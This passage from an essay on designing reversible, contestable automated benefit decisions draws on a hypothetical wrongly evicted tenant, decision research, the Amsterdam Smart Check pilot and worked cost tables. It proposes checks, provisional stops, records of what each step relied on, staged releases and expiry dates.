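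The two-period example leaves out another meaning of "irreversible." Sunstein argues that when people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean that they have lost something unlike anything they could get in exchange. This is different from permanence, since every act is irreversible in the trivial sense that time passes, and losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but unimportant. He accepts that people still make trade-offs, since nobody will pay an unlimited amount to save a species. Losing custody of a child is also a loss of this kind. An analyst can include it in a total harm of 100, but should not conclude that 100 units of something else would compensate for it.

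### What finality protects

People have to make irreversible plans around other people's decisions. Suppose a woman who has been awarded home care is considering a £3,000 stairlift. It would be worth £5,000 to her if her care continues, and nothing if the care ends and she has to move. She should buy it only if the chance that her care continues is above 60%. An agency that keeps her award under constant review may improve its decision but prevent her from making good use of the award. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) makes a similar point about companies, whose irreversible investments are especially sensitive to risk, and stresses the importance of stable and credible policy. Courts can also shift uncertainty in this way. Sunstein notes that judges who rule narrowly keep flexibility for later cases but leave other people with more to decide.

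Some promises work only if they are binding. For example, an agency might promise not to penalise claimants who report their own mistakes, but few will come forward if it can withdraw the promise afterwards. Sunstein calls the value of giving up flexibility *precommitment value*, and cites Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. However, a binding rule prevents good changes as well as bad ones, just as the rope would still have held Ulysses if the ship had been sinking.

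In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that evenly spaced, externally imposed deadlines reduced procrastination. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated that experiment and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. This undermines the self-control argument for binding deadlines but doesn't affect the case for the promise to claimants, which works by changing what other people expect the agency to do.

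Unlimited reopening can also favour whoever can afford it. Suppose each attempt to overturn a decision costs £400 and has an independent 30% chance of success, and the first success is final. Someone who can pay for five attempts has an 83% chance of winning, while someone who can pay for one has 30%. Limiting each side to one attempt would remove that advantage. But a short deadline can favour the same people, because they find out about errors sooner and can hire help at once. The case for limits is strongest when they stop a well-funded agency from reopening a decision against a claimant, and weaker when they stop a claimant who has only just discovered the agency's mistake.

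Finally, officials may take less care if they know somebody can correct them later. In the two-period example, reversible action is worth 24 when p is 0.8. If reversibility made officials careless enough to lower p to 0.7, reversible action would be worth 16, the same as careful officials would achieve by waiting. The experiments on reversible choices provide only indirect evidence about whether officials behave this way.

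### Whether people prefer what they cannot change

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether people are happier with choices they can change. They taught photography to Harvard students, who each printed two photographs that mattered to them and had to give one up. Only some students could swap the prints during the next few days. Students asked to predict their feelings expected that being able to swap would make no difference. In fact, students' preference for the print they kept grew more when they could not swap it.

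The difference seemed to last after the chance to swap had expired, though by then it was only marginally significant. The comparison rested on 25 students, and Gilbert and Ebert left out the only student who asked to swap. They also recognised that students with a final choice might simply have chosen more carefully, since all the students knew in advance whether their choice was final.

Their next experiment ruled out that explanation. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and then chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. They learned whether they could exchange the poster during the next month only after they had chosen. Half of them then predicted how they would rank the posters after writing about them for 15 minutes, and the other half wrote about the posters for 15 minutes and ranked them again. Among those who ranked them again, the chosen poster rose by an average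 of 0.71 places if the choice was final and barely moved if it was not. When Gilbert and Ebert described the experiment to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange their poster.

Their explanation is that people make the best of what they cannot change, but keep looking for faults while they still have a choice. A later paper, *Keeping one's options open* (2011), supports part of this. In it, reversible choices reduced people's working memory and increased their regret, which fits the idea that they were still thinking about the decision.

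Li, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction*, tested the effect on a decision closer to those that software now makes. They asked 130 graduate students in Shanghai to choose one of three job candidates from real CVs. Satisfaction fell after the decision among students who could change it, although only 3 of those 64 did. The study was a variation on the original experiments, and the students again knew before choosing whether the choice was final. A review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, says that research has "unequivocally" found lower satisfaction with reversible choices. The word seems too strong given Gilbert and Ebert's small samples, though the later results are consistent with theirs.

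These experiments are also a poor argument against appeals. The students chose for themselves between options they liked about equally, and a mistake left them with a slightly less appealing poster. A tenant did not choose to lose her benefit, and even if she came to accept the loss, she still could not pay her rent. Gilbert and Ebert say that being able to change course is valuable when a dreadful mistake is likely. Their results are more relevant to someone choosing among several adequate care plans, who might be happier with a short switching period.

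### Who holds the option and who pays

The calculation so far has added everybody's gains and losses together. An agency may look only at its own. Suppose the measure is an award of care. The applicant gets the 20 per period if the award is right, and the agency bears the loss if it is wrong. Now suppose instead that the measure is stopping a benefit. The agency saves 20 per period if it is right to stop, the claimant suffers the harm if it is wrong, and the agency pays the 10 for any reversal. These are the expected values:

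| Choice | Award: agency | Award: applicant | Stop: agency | Stop: claimant | Total in each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | −20 | 32 | 32 | −20 | 12 |
| Wait | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Act now, reversibly | −8 | 32 | 30 | −6 | 24 |

Acting reversibly is best overall in both cases, but the agency prefers another option in each. It would delay the award because waiting saves it money. The table leaves out the agency's spending on correct awards, which would give it another reason to delay. It would stop the benefit at once, with no provision for reversal, because reversal has an expected cost to the agency of 2 and protects only the claimant. Minimising its own losses can therefore make an agency both too slow to help and too quick to penalise.

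Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping an option open may fall on the people least able to bear it. His example is poor countries, which might be better off continuing to emit greenhouse gases than adopting strict limits to preserve the world's flexibility. The applicant for care is in a similar position. She goes without help for months while the agency gathers evidence, and her loss does not appear in the agency's accounts.

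Making the agency bear these losses would change its choice. If it had to make up the 16 that the applicant loses by waiting, delay would cost it 16 and a reversible award only 8. If it had to compensate the claimant for a wrongful stop, stopping reversibly would be worth 24 to it and stopping irreversibly 12. But compensation works only for losses that money can make good. An agency that delays care until an applicant has died can no longer provide that care, though it may owe her estate a payment.

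## Designing a process that can be changed later

An agency that had to pay for its wrong decisions would want a process it could correct cheaply, but it has to design the process before it knows what will go wrong. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not yet know what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

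Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage before they fix it. He also recommended keeping several options open and building many small units instead of a few large ones.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that being able to correct a decision costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend while the harms are unknown, since the mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial. He would settle for including some easily corrected options among those under development. His objection is weaker for the tenant's agency, because stopping benefits is not new. Officials already know that people who lose housing benefit fall behind with the rent, whatever software made the match.

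### Building in the chance to object

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that people's rights are safe only if developers treat the means of contesting a decision as a requirement at every stage of a system's life, an approach called *contestability by design*. By contrast, *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) reports that most submissions on an Australian discussion paper about AI ethics treated contesting as something that happens after a decision, such as an appeal. The tenant's appeal was of this kind, and it succeeded four weeks after her eviction.

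Alfrink and colleagues developed a framework of five features that a contestable system should have, including ways for staff to change its output and for outsiders to examine it. In *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), they acknowledge that nobody has validated the framework and that it gives practitioners few examples to follow. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that researchers also know little about how public-sector AI behaves inside the organisations that use it. The case for the design choices below therefore rests on a few field tests, experience from other fields and some arithmetic.

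### Checking first and stopping last

In the original process, the software stopped the tenant's benefit on the day of the match, and an official checked whose wages they were in week 12. The agency could reverse that order. Suppose it gets 1,000 payroll matches a month, and 300 of them attribute somebody else's wages to the claimant:

| Check | Matches checked | Price per check | Wrong matches found | Total price |
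|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare national insurance numbers | 1,000 | £0.10 | 200 | £100 |
| Ask the claimant | 800 | £2 | 60 | £1,600 |
| Call the employer | 740 | £15 | 30 | £11,100 |

These checks would find 290 of the 300 wrong matches for £12,800, or about £44 each. Doing the cheapest check first cuts the agency's calls from 1,000 to 740. None of the checks affects the claimant's payments, so the agency has nothing to undo if it drops the case.

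The larger expense is the benefit that the agency keeps paying during the checks. If the checks take four weeks and the benefit is £150 a week, the 700 people who did earn the wages receive £420,000. For simplicity, this example assumes that none of them is entitled to that money. If the agency recovers half of it, the new order costs about £770 for each wrongful stop prevented, including the checks. If the agency recovers nothing, the cost is about £1,490.

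Most wrongful stops would not lead to eviction. If one in twenty did, and each eviction caused £20,000 of harm, the average harm from evictions alone would be £1,000 per wrongful stop. The new order would then be worthwhile at the first figure but not clearly at the second. Finishing the checks in two weeks would reduce the two figures to about £410 and £770, so faster checking may matter more than better debt collection.

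The British child benefit case suggests that asking parents before stopping their payments can prevent many errors, since most of those who wrongly lost payments could have explained that they still lived in the country.

### A notice that the tenant can answer

Under the new order, a stop stays provisional until the tenant has had a chance to answer. She can use that chance only if the notice tells her what to dispute. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds that common methods of explaining a model's output reveal little about whether the decision was correct. A message that "income" had the largest effect on the result would not help the tenant, but the employer's name would, because she knows she never worked there.

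People can also miss a reason they have been given. *AppealMod* (Atreja et al., 2023) tested an appeal form for people banned from r/pics, a picture-sharing forum on Reddit. In the pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form wrote that they did not know the reason for their ban, although the forum's message had stated it. The researchers then made people copy the reason into the form before continuing. To make a reason harder to miss, a benefit agency could put a single question at the top of its letter: "Did you work for this employer in March?"

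Provisional payment is open to abuse, since someone who did earn the wages can deny it and collect four more weeks of benefit. Asking people for a little effort might discourage this. In the main trial, Atreja and colleagues randomly assigned 880 banned users either to the usual appeal process or to one that began with the form, which took about five minutes. Only 30% of those assigned the form completed it, so the volunteer moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read. They granted 42 appeals in the form group and 48 in the usual process, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People whose first message suggested a strong case were more likely to complete the form.

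This is encouraging, but the trial was too small to rule out that the form prevented about half of the appeals that would have succeeded. Benefit claimants also differ from banned forum users. A claimant who does not finish a form may be in hospital or unable to read it, so an agency should not treat an unfinished form as an admission. It can limit abuse more safely by allowing one provisional period per match, setting a firm date for the decision, and recovering any overpayment in small instalments.

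### Recording what each step relied on

The tenant's original file listed the wages as hers without giving a reason. In the new file, every entry lists the entries it relies on. The earnings figure relies on the match, a demand for overpaid benefit relies on the earnings figure, and a fraud flag relies on the demand. If a caseworker withdraws the match, the software can follow these links to all three. It cancels any entry that has no other support and sends the rest to a caseworker, who might find that part of the demand concerns a genuine change in the rent.

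In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores the reasons for each conclusion and revises the conclusion when a reason fails. Building such a program is easier than persuading busy staff to record their reasons or tracking the copies of data that leave the agency. EU law generally requires an organisation to pass a correction on to everyone to whom it disclosed the data, which it can do only if it has kept a list. Records also let an auditor see whether objections achieve anything, since, as Tran points out, tracing a challenge through to an actual correction requires records of the decisions in between.

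Keeping old records conflicts with the duty to delete personal data that an organisation no longer needs. If the agency deletes the payroll entry after a year, it may be unable to recalculate the claim later, as happened with the old Australian payslips. If it keeps the entry, a false accusation stays on file, where an official might misread it or a hacker might steal it. The GDPR also provides for restriction, in which an organisation stores the data but may use them only for limited purposes, such as a legal claim. The agency could hide the withdrawn match from caseworkers, let only a reviewer open it, and delete it once the deadline for a challenge has passed.

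The finding that the tenant and her namesake are different people is worth keeping longer than the rest of the record. If the agency deletes it, next month's payroll check may produce the same match.

### Releasing in stages

An agency can learn what harm a new rule does while that harm is still small by introducing the rule in stages. It first runs the rule without acting on the results, then uses it in one district, and expands only if the results there meet conditions it set in advance.

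Amsterdam followed a similar course with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's first test in May 2022, in which the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They changed the weight the model gave to different past cases, after which it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

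The city then piloted the model on real applications from April to July 2023. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the government's Algorithm Register, staff checked each result and made the final decision. The Pulitzer Center reports that some biases remained, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system. The city therefore learned, while staff were still making the decisions, that its earlier correction had not been enough.

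A stage has to be large and long enough to reveal the harm. If 1% of stops are wrong, a trial with 200 stops has a 13% chance of including no wrong ones. In the tenant's case, the eviction came seven weeks after the stop, so a four-week trial would have recorded no evictions however bad the rule was.

Somebody also needs the power to enforce the conditions. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council's comments led the city to remove age and some other variables from the model, but when the council asked the city to abandon the experiment in March 2022, the city went ahead. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites research that found a similar gap in Canada's federal register of AI systems, which lets the public see the systems but not contest them. A further weakness of the Dutch register is that its entry for Smart Check,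 last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still claims that it selects cases better than staff do. The tenant's agency could let a claimants' panel suspend the matching rule if more than 1% of stops prove wrong.

### Keeping staff who can decide

If the agency withdraws the rule, caseworkers will have to handle the matches themselves. At 45 minutes per match, 1,000 matches would occupy about five of them full-time. Paying five people to wait for a failure would be wasteful, and their skills would fade, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests.

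The agency could instead send a random 5% of matches to caseworkers who decide without seeing the software's result. That is about fifty matches a month, which would take about 38 hours, or one person's working week. Each of eight caseworkers would get about six. Nobody knows whether six a month would keep a caseworker competent, but the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended similar practice for pilots in 2013, when it encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand more often because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their skills.

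The random share also lets the agency compare the two routes, which it should do before assuming that the manual one is fairer. When Amsterdam checked its caseworkers' past decisions, it found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the first model's bias.

### Expiry dates

A rule with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. Such dates have a mixed record in legislation. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it later extended the other two several times. It ended the bulk collection of phone records under one of those powers only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. The leak gave members a specific issue to decide when the deadline forced a vote.

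Between 1976 and 1981, about three dozen US states passed laws that would close agencies unless the legislature renewed them. By 1990 roughly a third of those states had repealed or suspended the laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. Texas kept its law, gave a commission its own staff to review each agency, and has since abolished dozens of agencies. But in 2017 its legislature did not renew the medical licensing board in time, and the governor had to call a special session.

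An expiry date therefore seems to lead to a real review when someone independent has the staff and evidence to do it. The tenant's agency could let the matching rule lapse after two years unless an outside reviewer has published the number of wrongful stops. The agency also has to decide what happens if the rule lapses. In this case, payments would continue and caseworkers would take over the matches, so a missed deadline would burden the agency rather than its claimants.

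### Rehearsing a reversal

An agency may wrongly believe that it can reverse a decision. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which stores software code for its customers, accidentally deleted data from the main database. The company then discovered that none of its five ways of backing up or copying data was working reliably. One kind of backup had been failing unnoticed because the warning emails never arrived. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier.

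A benefit agency could rehearse correcting an error twice a year, using an invented claimant in a test copy of its system. Staff would enter a false match, let it stop payments, create a debt and trigger a fraud flag, then withdraw it and time how long everything takes to return to normal. They could also try to contact 50 former claimants to see how many addresses still work. A rehearsal takes staff away from real claims for a day or two, and it cannot show how a landlord would respond. But it would give the agency an estimate of how hard errors are to correct, which Croy thought people lacked when designing a new technology.

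### The redesigned benefit stop

With these changes, the tenant's case might go as follows. The employer's record has no national insurance number, so the first check is inconclusive.

| When | What happens | Her benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The software records a possible match, based on name and date of birth only | Continues |
| Week 1 | The agency asks her by letter and text message whether she worked for the employer | Continues |
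| Week 2 | She says no, and a caseworker calls the employer | Continues |
| Week 3 | The employer gives the other woman's address, and the caseworker withdraws the match and everything that relied on it | Continues |

She never misses a rent payment, so she keeps the flat, borrows nothing and has no eviction on file. She still worries for two weeks and has to spend time answering the agency.

The result is less certain if she misses the messages and the employer wrongly confirms the match. A caseworker would then stop her benefit in week 5. If the landlord acts as quickly as before, he will evict her in week 12. An appeal that took 11 weeks from the stop, as in the original process, would again be too late. The agency therefore has to base its deadline on how quickly the landlord would evict her. If a second official must decide within four weeks of the stop, the unpaid benefit can reach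 her by week 9, although she may already owe late fees.

Based on the figures above, ten wrong matches a month would still pass all the checks, and some of the people affected would not ask for a review. The new process would also not help first-time applicants or the tenant in the original case, who would still need a flat, a deposit, and a landlord willing to overlook the eviction on her file.
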